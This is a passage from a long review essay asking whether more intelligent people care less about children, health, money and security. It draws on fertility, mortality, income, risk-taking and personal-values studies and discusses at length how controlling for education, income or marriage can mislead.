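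Among women who became mothers later, the direction reversed. It also reversed for 18 of the 33 links when Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui compared women who had their first child at the same age. So a woman whose genes predict a long education tends to start her family later, which leaves her with fewer children overall. But she tends to have slightly more children than other women who started when she did, which a general dislike of having children would not easily explain.

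Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui also considered whether the scores might reflect how much people want children. They rejected this because it would not explain why the links are weaker among richer and better-educated people. In their model, a difference in wishes should matter more for such people. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the model being right. The reversal also leaves out women who never had children, because it is based on age at first birth, and they are the group in which Kanazawa found a lasting difference.

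Some American evidence also counts against the theory. In *Education Differences in Intended and Unintended Fertility*, Musick, England and colleagues (2009) studied white and Black women in the NLSY79, the survey Meisenberg used. Less educated women earned lower wages, as the theory assumes, but the wage difference explained little of the difference in family size.

### Unplanned births

Musick and colleagues found that less educated women didn't want more children than other women did, and that they had more mainly because they had more unintended births.

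A small number of unplanned births is enough to produce a gap as large as the one found in America. Suppose there are two groups of a hundred women, and every woman wants two children. In the first group, each woman has exactly two. In the second, 17 women have an unplanned third. The second group then has 0.17 more children per woman, even though all the women wanted the same number. If smarter women use contraception more reliably, that alone will give them smaller families.

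However, unplanned births don't always increase the number of children a woman has. Researchers count a birth as unintended if the mother didn't want another child or if she wanted one later. A woman who planned to have children at 28 and 31 but had them at 21 and 31 had one unintended birth, but no more children than she wanted.

It is also unclear why less educated women report more unintended births. *Best of Intentions*, a study of mothers in the NLSY79, disputes the common view that they know less about contraception or are worse at using it. After the researchers adjusted for disadvantages early in the mothers' education, those with less schooling were no more likely to call a birth unintended. The researchers suggest that the exact timing of a birth matters more to women whose education and careers it would disrupt. A woman without educational or career plans has less reason to delay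 a pregnancy by a year. If so, the difference in unintended births again need not mean that the two groups differ in how much they want a family.

### Finding a partner

Most people want a partner before they have a child, so the number of children they have depends partly on whether they find one. Finding a partner matters a great deal for how many children Swedish men have. Kolk and Barclay (2021), in *Do income and marriage mediate the relationship between cognitive ability and fertility?*, linked the Swedish military test scores to tax and marriage records. The figures here come from their 2020 working paper.

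Low income partly explained why the lowest-scoring men had the fewest children. Among men with similar incomes and education, the highest scorers had slightly fewer children than average scorers. This difference may not reflect a weaker wish for a family, because it disappeared when Kolk and Barclay compared brothers. Of two brothers with similar incomes, the one with the higher score typically had more children.

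Marriage explained more of the difference, since the highest scorers were about 20 percentage points more likely than the lowest to have married by 45. Among men who had married, test scores made little difference to family size, and even the lowest-scoring group had only about 0.1 fewer children. Kolk and Barclay conclude that low-scoring men have few children mainly because they fail to attract a long-term partner, and nothing in these results suggests that they want children less.

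Among Swedish men who never married, those with high intelligence scores were more likely to be childless than those with average scores. Some of the childless men could have chosen not to have a family, which would fit the idea that intelligence goes with rejecting family life, but others may have wanted one and not found a partner. There were too few of these men to affect the overall pattern.

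The effect of marriage is less clear for women. Meisenberg cites a British study in which women who never married had higher childhood IQs than those who did, while men who never married had lower ones. In his own American data, women with higher IQs spent more years married than equally educated women with lower IQs, but among white women more education reduced those years by almost the same amount.

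### Religion and gender roles

Two of Meisenberg's routes come closer to values. Churchgoing turned out to work in the wrong direction to explain the gap. People with higher IQs went to church slightly more often, and among white Americans, people who went more often had slightly more children. (Church attendance is not the same as belief, which the survey didn't measure.)

Attitudes to gender roles explained a little of the difference. The survey asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "A woman's place is in the home, not in the office or shop". Smarter people agreed less, and people who agreed less had fewer children. For white women, multiplying these two associations gives about −0.02, or −0.03 if you include the effect of education on attitudes. That is about a fifth of the total link between intelligence and number of children. The difference in stated values is real,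 but the statements are about who should work and who should look after the home, so a woman can reject all of them without wanting fewer children.

### Why controlling for education doesn't settle the matter

Education, income and marriage are possible *mediators*, meaning steps through which intelligence might affect family size. Researchers often test a mediator by comparing people who have the same level of education, similar incomes or the same marital status. Smarter women might have fewer children than other women overall, but not fewer than equally educated women. That pattern would not prove that education causes the gap.

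Comparing only women with the same education can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose 40 of 100 women with high scores don't want children, compared with 20 of 100 women with low scores. Every woman who doesn't want children goes to university, every woman who does want them leaves school at 18, and all of them get what they want. Fewer of the high scorers then have children. But the gap vanishes within each education group, because no graduate has children and every woman who left school at 18 does. The women's wishes determined both how long they studied and whether they had children, so education caused none of the difference, even though it seems to explain all of it.

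Income and marriage raise the same problem. Meisenberg measured family income at ages 28 to 37, when many people were having children, so having children may have lowered income as well as income affecting how many children people had. Couples may also marry because they want a baby, so part of the apparent effect of marriage may be an effect of wanting children.

Even the difference that remains after these comparisons may not come from smarter people wanting fewer children. Kanazawa argues that the strain of combining a career with motherhood is unlikely to explain why brighter women are more often childless, because the link remained when he controlled for education and earnings. But he measured earnings at 23, which had almost no correlation with what the same people earned later. When he used average earnings across four ages, the link between women's intelligence and childlessness was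 no longer statistically significant. He attributes this to childless women having more time for their careers, which is plausible, but he can't tell from his data whether the childlessness or the higher earnings came first.

Results also depend on how accurately intelligence and education are measured, because the two overlap so much that the better-measured one tends to be credited with the effects of both. In some American studies, education accounts for the whole link between intelligence and family size. Kanazawa's data include eleven ability tests but only a six-point scale for education, and there intelligence accounts for the whole link between education and motherhood.

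### How much is left for a difference in wanting children

Because of these problems, what people say they want is a better guide than the difference a statistical model leaves unexplained. In the 1958 British cohort, for every 15 extra IQ points, about five more women in every hundred intended to have no children. If they would otherwise have wanted two each, that comes to 0.1 fewer children wanted per woman. After all of Kanazawa's controls, the difference is nearer 0.05, and some of that may reflect what women expected to give up by becoming mothers rather than how much they wanted to be mothers.

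In America, where the gap in family size is clearest, young women wanted and expected similar numbers of children whatever their level of education. Unintended births explain most of the difference in how many they had. Differences in how many children women wanted therefore seem to explain little of the American gap, although no American study described here compares those wishes directly with test scores.

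A fair estimate of the difference for women is therefore between zero and a tenth of a child per 15 IQ points, with the lower half of that range more likely. Among men, completed family size hardly differs with IQ, even though brighter young men in Britain more often said that they would stay childless. Even among British women with an IQ of 115, about 85% intended at age 23 to have children.

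## Do smarter people look after their health less?

Smarter people live longer on average, and most of their habits are healthier, with alcohol as the main exception. The claim that smarter people neglect their health has more evidence against it than the claims about security and reproduction. Higher intelligence is consistently linked to longer survival, while its link with family size is positive in some countries and negative in others.

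### Intelligence and survival

*Intelligence in youth and all-cause-mortality* (Calvin, Deary and colleagues, 2011) combined 16 studies that tested people in childhood or youth and recorded who died over the next 17 to 69 years. Testing people young matters because illness later in life can lower their scores. The studies covered 1,107,022 people, of whom 22,453 died, and all 16 found that people with higher scores were less likely to die. An extra 15 IQ points was associated with a 24% lower risk of death, similar for men and women.

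Sánchez-Izquierdo, Fernández-Ballesteros and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligence and life expectancy in late adulthood*, added six newer studies, for a total of 1,197,946 people and 52,667 deaths, and found a 22% lower risk of death. They describe this as the difference between people who score at least 15 points above average and everyone else. But those two groups differ by about 27 points on average, so if each 15 points lowers the risk by 24%, the difference should be nearly 40%. The 22% is therefore probably also a figure per 15 points. Sixteen of the 22 studies were in the earlier analysis, so the newer result is not an independent check on it. All the studies come from Europe, the United States or Australia.

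The most complete data come from Scotland. On 4 June 1947, teachers gave a 45-minute reasoning test to 70,805 children, about 94% of the Scottish schoolchildren born in 1936. *Childhood IQ and survival to 79* (Čukić, Brett and colleagues, 2017) traced 66,616 of them through health and death records and found a *hazard ratio* of 0.80 for each extra 15 IQ points. This means that among people still alive at a given age, such as 60, those with 15 more points were about 20% less likely to die in the following year.

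In the Scottish data, close to 460 out of 1,000 people with average scores died by the age of 79. At that rate, a hazard ratio of 0.80 means that about 390 out of 1,000 people with an IQ of 115 would die by the same age, which is 70 fewer. This comes from raising the share of average scorers who survive, 0.54, to the power of 0.80, which gives a survival share of 0.61 for people with an IQ of 115. Deaths fall by less than 20% because someone who avoids dying at 65 can still die at 75.

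The gap between the top and bottom of the scale is much larger. About 65% of the highest-scoring fifth of the children lived to 79, compared with about 45% of the lowest-scoring fifth.

Čukić and colleagues also divided the children into ten groups by score, and the risk of death fell at every step from the lowest group to the highest. Among Swedish men, by contrast, the number of children they had stopped rising at an IQ of about 100. The highest group in Čukić's study includes everyone with an IQ above about 119, so its data can't show whether the risk of death keeps falling among exceptionally intelligent people.

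### Causes of death

*Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death* (Calvin, Batty and colleagues, 2017) linked the test scores of 65,765 of the Scottish children to the causes of death listed on death certificates. Catherine Calvin, who led the study, also led the 2011 meta-analysis.

| Cause of death | Lower risk per 15 extra IQ points |
|---|---|
| Respiratory disease | 28% |
| Coronary heart disease | 25% |
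| Stroke | 24% |
| Injury | 19% |
| Cancers related to smoking | 18% |
| Digestive disease | 18% |
| Dementia | 16% |
| Suicide | 13% (could be zero) |
| Other cancers | 4% (could be zero) |

Smoking raises the risk of all three causes of death at the top of the table. The two rows for cancer also suggest that smoking plays a large part in the link between scores and mortality. People with higher scores had a 25% lower risk of dying from lung cancer, but there was no clear link between scores and deaths from breast or prostate cancer.

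Smarter people also have fewer fatal accidents. Calvin and colleagues cite a study of Danish men born in 1953, in which an intelligence score 15 points higher went with an 18% lower risk of death from injury by age 48, almost the same reduction as in Scotland. The figure for suicide combines different results for men and women. Higher scores went with a 20% lower risk among Scottish men, but there was no clear link among women.

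Deaths from diabetes may partly reflect how well people follow treatment, because many people with the disease have to manage it every day. *Cognitive function in adolescence and the risk for premature diabetes* covers nearly 2.3 million Israelis who took intelligence tests at 16 to 19, before military service. Over the next two decades or so, the lowest-scoring fifth had 1.8 times the risk of death of the highest-scoring fifth, but seven times the risk of a death related to diabetes. These gaps shrank when the researchers adjusted for differences such as weight, schooling and neighbourhood. The lowest scorers may also have been more likely to develop diabetes, so how well people followed treatment may not explain the whole gap in diabetes deaths.

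Smarter people also tend to have fewer illnesses. Der, Batty and Deary (2009), in *The association between IQ in adolescence and a range of health outcomes*, studied 7,476 Americans at age 40. Those who had scored higher on intelligence tests in youth had lower rates of five of the nine diagnosed medical conditions studied, and of 15 of the 33 common health problems.

### Smoking, drinking and other habits

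*Intelligence in youth and health behaviours in middle age* (Wraw, Der and colleagues, 2018) looked at the habits of people in the same American survey, the NLSY79, at about age 52. The table compares the lowest- and highest-scoring thirds, using the paper's counts of about 7,000 people. The survey deliberately included extra people from disadvantaged groups, so the percentages don't describe Americans in general.

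| Habit | Lowest third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|
| Smokes | 32% | 15% |
| Had a sugary drink in the past week | 62% | 41% |
| Never reads nutrition labels on new foods | 25% | 10% |
| Does no strength training, though able to | 61% | 49% |
| Flosses | 70% | 83% |
| Snacked between meals in the past week | 81% | 89% |
| Drank alcohol in the past month | 41% | 69% |
| Had six or more drinks on one occasion in the past month | 14% | 15% |

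Smoking shows one of the clearest differences. Among people of the same age, sex and ethnic group, the odds of smoking were 40% lower for each extra 15 IQ points. Smarter people are also more likely to quit. Among the Danish men born in 1953, for each extra 15 points at age 18, the odds of being a smoker at 51 were 33% lower and the odds of being an ex-smoker were 38% higher, according to a result cited by Wraw and colleagues.

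Other habits differ less. Higher scorers were less likely to get either almost no exercise or a great deal of it. They ate fast food about as often as everyone else and were slightly more likely to skip meals. Across all the habits, the typical correlation between intelligence and healthy behaviour was 0.12, so test scores account for only about 1.4% of the variation in these habits.

In these data, Kanazawa is wrong that intelligent people smoke more, but partly right that they drink more. Far more of the high scorers drank at all, and among drinkers in the upper half of the scale, drinks per week rose with score. High-scoring drinkers were less likely to binge (21% had done so in the past month, compared with 34% of low-scoring drinkers). But because more of the high scorers drank, the share of people who binged was about the same among all high scorers as among all low scorers.

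Earlier studies disagree about whether smarter people drink more heavily. Higher intelligence in adolescence went with more heavy drinking at about 50 in a British group born in 1946, but with less binge drinking at the same age in a British group born in 1958. Definitions may explain part of the conflict, since the first study counted more than three drinks on one occasion as heavy for a man, and more than two for a woman. Wraw and colleagues also cite studies in which smarter people were less likely to go to hospital or die because of drinking. Smarter people may therefore drink more often but do themselves less harm.

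### Why smarter people live longer

The advantages of a comfortable childhood don't explain much of the link between intelligence and survival. Nine of the studies in the 2011 meta-analysis recorded the family's social position, and adjusting for it made almost no difference. Such adjustments can miss a lot, because a father's occupation is only a rough guide to home life. *Intelligence and all-cause mortality in the 6-Day Sample* (Iveson, Čukić and colleagues, 2017) avoided this problem by comparing 727 of the Scottish children with 1,580 of their younger siblings. An extra 15 points went with a 24% lower risk of death in the whole sample and a 21% lower risk within families.

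People's own schooling and work as adults seem to matter more. When Calvin and colleagues adjusted for adult social position in the five studies that allowed it, the link between intelligence and survival shrank by 34%. It shrank by 54% when they adjusted for education in six studies. A 24% lower risk of death would therefore become about 16% after adjusting for social position, or 11% after adjusting for education.

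One likely reason is that children who do well in tests stay at school longer and get safer, better-paid jobs. Many working-class Scots born in 1936 began their careers in mines, shipyards or factories, where the air could damage their lungs. But as with family size, the adjustments can't prove that schooling and work explain this much of the link, because education and intelligence overlap heavily.

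Healthier habits explain another part of the link between intelligence and survival. In a second group of Scots, Calvin and colleagues found that adjusting for smoking reduced the link by 12 to 27% for most causes of death, and by half for lung cancer. Smoking could explain more of the link than this, because a single record of whether someone smokes doesn't show how much they have smoked over a lifetime. Calvin and colleagues expect the link to weaken in later generations if smoking and dangerous work become less common.

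The *system integrity* theory offers an explanation that doesn't depend on people's decisions. It holds that a high test score is partly a sign of a body that is well put together as a whole, and so copes better with disease. The main evidence comes from reaction times, measured by how quickly people press a button when they see a signal. This task takes very little reasoning and involves no decisions about health. Yet Deary and Der (2005), in *Reaction time explains IQ's association with death*, found that IQ no longer clearly predicted death once they adjusted for reaction time, though it still did after they adjusted for education, social class and smoking. In a later study, *Reaction times match IQ for major causes of mortality*, reaction times predicted deaths from the major causes about as well as IQ did.

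But reaction time is a weak test of the theory. Čukić and colleagues note that mental speed is a basic part of intelligence, and that a sign of a sound body that depends less on the mind would be more convincing. Illness can also slow a person's reactions before it kills them. The Scottish results give the theory little support, because adjusting for the children's height and physical disabilities hardly changed the link, and because one might expect a generally sound body to protect against breast and prostate cancer as well as heart disease.

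Some of the same genes may affect both intelligence and health. Sánchez-Izquierdo and colleagues describe an analysis of twins from the United States, Sweden and Denmark that found a small correlation between intelligence and lifespan, with genes accounting for 95% of it. The comparison of Scottish siblings doesn't rule out a genetic explanation, because brothers and sisters differ in many of their genes. *What genome-wide association studies reveal* (Deary, Harris and Hill, 2019) reports a *genetic correlation* of 0.36 between intelligence and how long people's parents lived, which means that genetic variants that go with higher test scores also tend to go with longer-lived parents.

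A genetic link could still work through decisions, schooling or jobs. For example, a variant that makes it slightly easier to learn to read could help people do better at school and work in offices rather than mines, and so live longer. Genes would then explain the link between intelligence and lifespan, even though the variant has no direct effect on the heart or lungs. Deary, Harris and Hill stress that a genetic correlation doesn't show why two traits go together or which affects the other.

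### Does living longer mean valuing health more?

These studies measured deaths, illnesses and habits, which don't directly show how much people value their health. Smarter people may be better at protecting their health without valuing it more. Martin, for example, cared no more about his health than Paul did, but he knew which painkillers to avoid.

The link between intelligence and survival tends to be stronger where people can do more to protect themselves. It is strong for lung cancer and very weak for cancers unrelated to smoking. It was also slightly stronger among the Scots for deaths up to the age of 65 than for later ones, and Čukić and colleagues suggest that early deaths are easier to prevent. You would expect this pattern if smarter people were better at looking after themselves, but also if they cared more and tried harder, so it can't separate the two explanations.

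Someone can care less about health and still live longer. Suppose Ruth spends ten minutes a day on her health, taking her blood pressure tablets and going for a short walk. Joan spends an hour a day preparing herbal remedies that do nothing, and she doesn't take her own tablets because she thinks the remedies have replaced them. Ruth may well outlive Joan.

Smoking is harder to explain this way, since most smokers today know that cigarettes are dangerous. But people who know the danger and want to stop still differ in how patient they are, how much stress they are under and how many of their friends smoke. So smarter people could quit more often because they have easier circumstances or more self-control, rather than a stronger wish to be healthy.

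Smarter people's less healthy habits, such as drinking more often than average, also suggest that they don't put health first in general. Many seem willing to accept some risk from alcohol in return for benefits such as company and relaxation.

People can also want health for the sake of other things. A woman with an interesting job, a good pension and plans for her retirement has more to lose by dying at 60 than a woman who expects her later years to be poor and lonely. If smarter people more often have such prospects, they have an extra reason to give up smoking, even if they value health for its own sake only as much as everyone else does.

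## Do smarter people pursue money and safety less?

People with higher test scores earn more on average and are more willing to wait for a larger reward. They take risky bets slightly more often when the worst outcome is winning nothing, but there is no clear evidence that they are more willing to risk money they already have. Most of this evidence counts against the claim that smarter people pursue money and safety less, though we can infer much less from it about how much they care about either.

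### Income

In *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, Strenze (2015) reprints his 2007 meta-analysis of studies that tested people's intelligence and recorded their income at least three years later. Across 31 samples with 58,758 people, the correlation between intelligence and income was 0.20 after he corrected for measurement errors, such as people misreporting their pay. It was 0.23 in the 15 samples best suited to the question, where people took the test before age 19 on average and reported their income after 29. All the samples come from Western countries, mostly the United States.

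Intelligence and income therefore share about 5% of their variation. If two people were picked at random, the one with the higher intelligence score would earn more about 57% of the time. Parents' income predicted people's own income about as well as intelligence did, with a correlation of 0.20.

As with family size, measuring income too early in life gives a misleading answer. Among people aged 20 to 24, the correlation between intelligence and income was close to zero, probably because many of the brightest were still studying or had just started work. It was 0.27 at ages 30 to 34, 0.31 at 35 to 39, and around 0.24 among older people.

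Smarter people could earn more without wanting money more, because they may be better at well-paid work. Strenze also describes the theory that colleges and employers select people partly by their test scores, which would raise the pay of high scorers even if the tests measured nothing useful. Having better-off parents explains some of the link, but intelligence still predicts income among people whose parents had similar education, jobs and earnings.

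### Wealth and debt

Wealth measures security better than income does. *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007) examined both in the NLSY79, the American survey that Meisenberg used to study family size. Other things being equal, each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year, or roughly $3,500 to $9,200 for 15 points. But the study found no statistically significant link between IQ and wealth.

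In *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), an Ohio State University press release about the research, Zagorsky concludes that IQ "has really no relationship to your wealth", which is a stronger claim than his result supports. If people with 15 extra IQ points saved a tenth of their extra income for twenty years, they would have $7,000 to $18,500 more by their mid-forties, before interest. That difference is easy to miss because house prices, inheritances and divorces change people's wealth by far more. Zagorsky also compared people in similar circumstances, which can hide part of any effect of intelligence.

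He found that debt problems didn't steadily rise or fall with IQ. Among people with IQs of 75 or below, 7.7% had reached the limit on their credit cards, compared with 12.1% at an IQ of 90, 5.4% at 115 and about 6% above 125. The figure for the lowest scorers may understate their debt problems, because people without a credit card can't reach its limit.

Zagorsky thinks smarter people may save less of what they earn. In Tripoli's radio report *Rich doesn't equal smart* (2007), he guesses that some of them get into debt because they take financial risks, believing they can always earn more money. If he is right, they save little because they already feel safe, and would save more if they doubted they could find another job.

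### The highest earners

If very intelligent people lost interest in money, their earnings should level off or fall towards the top of the IQ scale. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) reports a pattern that looks similar at first. The study linked the wages of 59,000 Swedish men to their scores on the army's compulsory test. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, they stayed at the equivalent of an IQ of about 115, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

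However, this result describes the intelligence of rich men and doesn't show whether the most intelligent men are rich. Luck or family connections could lift men of ordinary ability into the top 1% without making the most intelligent men any poorer. The University of Amsterdam (2023) quotes the view that luck and social background probably play a major role.

The levelling-off also seems to be specific to Sweden. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, examined similar military and earnings records for Finnish men. The average score of men at the 90th percentile of earnings was higher than 68% of all scores, while the average for the top 1% of earners was higher than 80%. Terviö could not explain why Sweden was different. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö later studied more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway, in a paper quoted by Cowen (2024) in the Marginal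 Revolution blog post *IQ matters more at the very top*. In both countries the link between earnings and ability was steepest among the top earners, and hardly any of them had very low scores.

Terviö also grouped men by test score and compared the groups' average earnings. Earnings rose across the whole range of scores, and rose fastest near the top. His highest group was the top 1% of scorers, equivalent to an IQ above about 135, so these data reach further up the scale than the Swedish figures on family size. They show no sign that highly intelligent men turn away from money. However, Terviö weighted the parts of the test to predict earnings as well as possible, so his score isn't a pure measure of intelligence.

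### Waiting for a larger reward

People's choices are a better measure of what they want than their earnings are. In a typical experiment on patience, a researcher offers someone £50 today or £60 in a month. People who often take the smaller, earlier sum show strong *delay discounting*, meaning that a reward loses much of its value for them when they have to wait for it.

Shamosh and Gray (2008) combined 24 studies and found a correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and delay discounting, according to Lilleholt's *Cognitive ability and risk aversion* (2019), so smarter people tended to be more willing to wait for larger rewards. The link is about as strong as the one between intelligence and income.

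Patience helps people build up security, because saving for a pension means giving up money now. If smarter people cared less about security, you might expect them to take £50 now over £60 in a month. But someone may also take the £50 because the rent is due tomorrow, and people with lower scores tend to have less money. Others may not notice that the extra £10 is a 20% return in a month, far more than any savings account pays. Both would look impatient even if they cared about their future as much as anyone else.

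Smarter people are more patient but, in Zagorsky's data, not clearly richer, which is slightly puzzling. This may be because people who expect their pay to rise have less need to save early, however patient they are.

### Taking risks

Researchers call people *risk averse* if they prefer a safer option even though a riskier one would pay at least as much on average. Lilleholt's meta-analysis covers experiments in which people made such choices, and leaves out studies that asked them how cautious they were. He separated gambles in which people could only win from those in which they could only lose and those in which they could do either. In the table, a negative correlation means that smarter people were less risk averse.

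| Possible outcomes | Studies | People | Correlation between ability and risk aversion (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains only | 97 | 90,723 | −0.07 (−0.10 to −0.05) |
| Gains or losses | 41 | 50,936 | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Losses only | 12 | 4,544 | −0.05 (−0.13 to 0.04) |

Smarter people took slightly more risks when they could only gain. The correlation between ability and caution was −0.07, so the two share about half of one percent of their variation. Lilleholt found no clear link in gambles where people could lose money, which most resemble a threat to someone's security. The evidence on gambles where people could only lose is thin and would fit a small link in either direction.

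Even the small link for gains may have little to do with how much people value safety. Suppose Nadia and Tom both want to win as much as possible on average and don't mind risk. Each can have £40 for certain or a 30% chance of winning £150. The gamble is worth 0.3 × £150 = £45 on average, so Nadia takes it. Tom miscalculates its value as £35 and takes the £40. The researcher records Tom as more risk averse than Nadia, although they differ only in arithmetic.

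Tom's mistake could just as easily have made him look reckless. If the certain sum had been £50 and he had valued the gamble at £55, he would have taken a bet that Nadia turned down. Whether people who make more errors look cautious or bold therefore depends on the design of the test. Lilleholt describes an experiment by Andersson and colleagues (2016) in which people with lower ability seemed more cautious than others when 80% of the possible answers counted as risk averse, but less cautious when 50% did. Someone who answers at random will look cautious 80% of the time on the first version and 50% of the time on the second, whatever their preferences.

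Lilleholt checked whether this feature of the tests explained why studies of gains disagreed, and found no sign that it did. Random errors can create a false link between intelligence and risk-taking, but it isn't clear that they created this one.

Smarter people may also be more likely to think of a small gamble as one of many. Someone might be offered a choice between £8 for certain and a coin toss for £20 or nothing. If they take the toss once, they have an even chance of getting nothing. But if they take it a hundred times, they can expect about £1,000, compared with £800 from always taking the £8, and have only about a 2% chance of ending up with less than £800. A person who sees this may take the toss because, over a lifetime of small bets, taking such gambles is a fairly safe way to make money.

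The stakes in these experiments were too small for us to learn much about security. Among the studies of gains that reported payments, the average payment for the whole experiment was about $30. More than half of the studies of gains used students, whose narrower range of intelligence may have weakened the link.

In an older meta-analysis listed by Strenze, covering ten studies and 1,020 people, smarter people were involved in slightly fewer traffic accidents (a correlation of −0.12). This fits the lower rates of fatal injury among smarter people in Scotland and Denmark. As with health, though, smarter people may be better at avoiding danger rather than keener to avoid it.

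### Caring less, or having enough?

None of these studies asked people how much money matters to them. Psychologists measure this with *materialism scales*, questionnaires that ask, for example, whether people admire those who own expensive things or would be happier if they could buy more. To find out whether smarter people are less materialistic, a researcher would have to compare people's answers with their intelligence test scores. Education is a poor substitute for the test, because people who care little about money may be more willing to spend six years on a history doctorate.

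Even with a good intelligence test, smarter people earn more on average, so they may seem indifferent to money when they are only satisfied with what they have. Suppose Grace earns £60,000 and owns her home, while Helen earns £20,000 and rents. Helen says more money would make her happier, and Grace says it wouldn't really. An extra £1,000 would raise Helen's income by 5% and Grace's by less than 2%. If both judge a pay rise by the percentage, it matters three times as much to Helen, although they have the same attitude to money. Some theories also hold that people who feel secure turn to other aims.

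Comparing people with the same income, the obvious solution, can make ability and the desire for money look related when they aren't. For example, a group of a hundred people might have 50 who are highly able and 50 who are less able. In each half, 25 want money badly and 25 don't much care, so the two traits are unrelated. Suppose people with both high ability and a strong desire for money earn high pay, people with neither earn low pay, and everyone else earns middling pay. Among the 50 people on middling pay, all the highly able ones care little about money, because otherwise they would earn more, and all the less able ones want it badly. A researcher who compared people on equal pay would wrongly conclude that intelligence makes people less interested in money.

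University professors may be a real example of smart people who pursue money less. Zagorsky remarks that they are very smart, but that you don't see many Porsches in university car parks. Many of them could probably have earned more elsewhere, so they may well care less about money than equally paid people in other jobs. But that would reflect the kind of person who becomes a professor, so it would tell us very little about intelligent people in general.

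A better study would ask people about money before they had earned much of it. Researchers could give teenage siblings an intelligence test and a materialism scale. If those who scored higher on the intelligence test cared less about money than their brothers and sisters did, past earnings could not be the reason. But bright teenagers may already feel secure because they expect to earn well, which could also explain the difference.

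Unexpected losses would help with that problem. Suppose a company's pension scheme collapses and its retired workers lose half their income. Most are too old to earn it back, however clever they are. Researchers who had already measured the pensioners' intelligence and concern about money could measure that concern again after the loss, and compare people with high and low intelligence scores who were left with similar amounts. If the high scorers had cared less only because they had enough, they should now be as worried as the low scorers. If they were still less concerned, that would be much better evidence that they valued money less.

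## Which values do smarter people say they hold, and do they act on them?

People with higher test scores tend to rate independence and other people's welfare as more important, and security, tradition and conformity as less important. The lower rating for security is some of the most direct evidence that smarter people care less about an evolutionary goal. But the difference is small, and people also tend to rate security lower when they already have plenty of it. As for behaviour, smarter people commit fewer violent crimes and cooperate more in some experiments, though self-interest could explain much of the cooperation.

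### Schwartz's ten values

Much of this research uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Basic Human Values*, he defines values as broad goals that guide people's lives and argues that people in all cultures recognise the same ten. The table shows which of the ten were linked to general intelligence in *Cognitive Ability and Personal Values* (Anglim and Marty, 2024), the largest study of the question. A dash means that Anglim and Marty highlight no link. The last column gives each value's correlation with years of education, which Schwartz reports for about 35,000 people in 20 countries.

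| Value | What it covers | Link with intelligence | Correlation with education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Positive | 0.19 |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | – | 0.16 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | – | 0.08 |
| Achievement | Personal success | – | 0.14 |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | – | 0.02 |
| Security | Safety and stability | Negative | −0.20 |
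| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social rules | Negative | −0.22 |
| Tradition | Respect for customs and religion | Negative | −0.22 |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to you | Positive | −0.04 |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Positive | 0.06 |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, in roughly the order of the table, so that universalism comes next to self-direction. People who care about one value tend to care about its neighbours, while values on opposite sides of the circle tend to conflict. For example, a nurse who takes an exciting job abroad gives up some stability. Schwartz calls security, conformity and tradition *conservation* values and contrasts them with openness to change, which consists mainly of self-direction and stimulation.

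None of the ten values is specifically about having children or staying healthy. Security comes closest to an evolutionary goal, but it covers the stability of society and of relationships as well as a person's own safety. Wanting to be rich counts towards power rather than security.

### How the questionnaire scores values against each other

People who take the Portrait Values Questionnaire read short descriptions of other people, such as someone who wants a lot of money and expensive things, and rate how similar they are to each one. In a common version, the ratings run from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me).

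Some people give high ratings to almost everything, so researchers often subtract each person's average rating from their rating for each value. Suppose Olivia gives security a 5 and averages 5 overall, while Peter gives it a 4.5 and averages 3.5. Olivia's adjusted score is 0 and Peter's is 1, so he counts as valuing security more, even though she rated it higher.

Subtracting each person's average rating from their rating of each value fits Schwartz's theory that people's choices depend on how important a value is to them relative to competing values. But the adjustment can lower a group's security score even if nobody in the group cares less about being safe. If smarter people rated self-direction one point higher than everyone else did and rated the other nine values the same, their average rating would be 0.1 higher, so their adjusted score for each of those nine values, including security,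 would be 0.1 lower. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* notes that some researchers criticise the adjustment, and it reports results with and without it.

### What Australian job applicants said

Anglim and Marty studied 15,552 Australian adults, aged 39 on average, who took ability tests and filled in the questionnaire while applying for jobs. Values had stronger links with intelligence than personality traits did, but all the links were weak, as Hedrih (2024) points out in *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds*.

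*Predicting Employee Attitudes to Workplace Diversity from Personality, Values, and Cognitive Ability*, a smaller study by Anglim, Sojo and colleagues, gives a better idea of the size of the difference. It covered 731 Australians who had taken similar tests as job applicants, some of whom may also be in the larger sample. Each person's conservation score was the sum of their ratings for the three conservation values, minus their ratings for self-direction and stimulation. The score had a correlation of −0.28 with intelligence, so the two share about 8% of their variation. If you picked two of these people at random, the smarter one would have the lower score about 59% of the time. But a lower score might mean only that the smarter person cares more about independence, not that they care less about security.

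The researchers calculated a similar score for how much people put their own pleasure, success and power ahead of other people's welfare. Its correlation with intelligence was −0.01. This gives no sign that smarter people are less interested in money, but the wish to be rich is only one of many things the score includes.

### Verbal knowledge and abstract reasoning

In the larger study, values were more closely related to crystallized intelligence, measured by a verbal test, than to fluid intelligence, measured by abstract reasoning. Hedrih reports that higher fluid intelligence was linked only to valuing security and tradition less. The other four values were linked only to crystallized intelligence.

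If better reasoning itself changed people's values, you would expect fluid intelligence to be linked to values at least as strongly as verbal ability is. Verbal ability depends more on what people have read and learned, so its stronger links suggest that schooling and upbringing matter. The influence could also run the other way, since someone who values independent thought may read more and so build a larger vocabulary. But security, the most relevant value here, is one of the two also linked to fluid intelligence, so verbal knowledge can't fully explain its link to intelligence.

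Two technical explanations seem too weak to account for these results. The first is that a less accurate test produces weaker correlations. In the smaller study, the abstract test had a reliability of 0.68 and the verbal test had a reliability of 0.81, where 1 would mean no measurement error. That difference would make the correlations for abstract reasoning only about 8% weaker.

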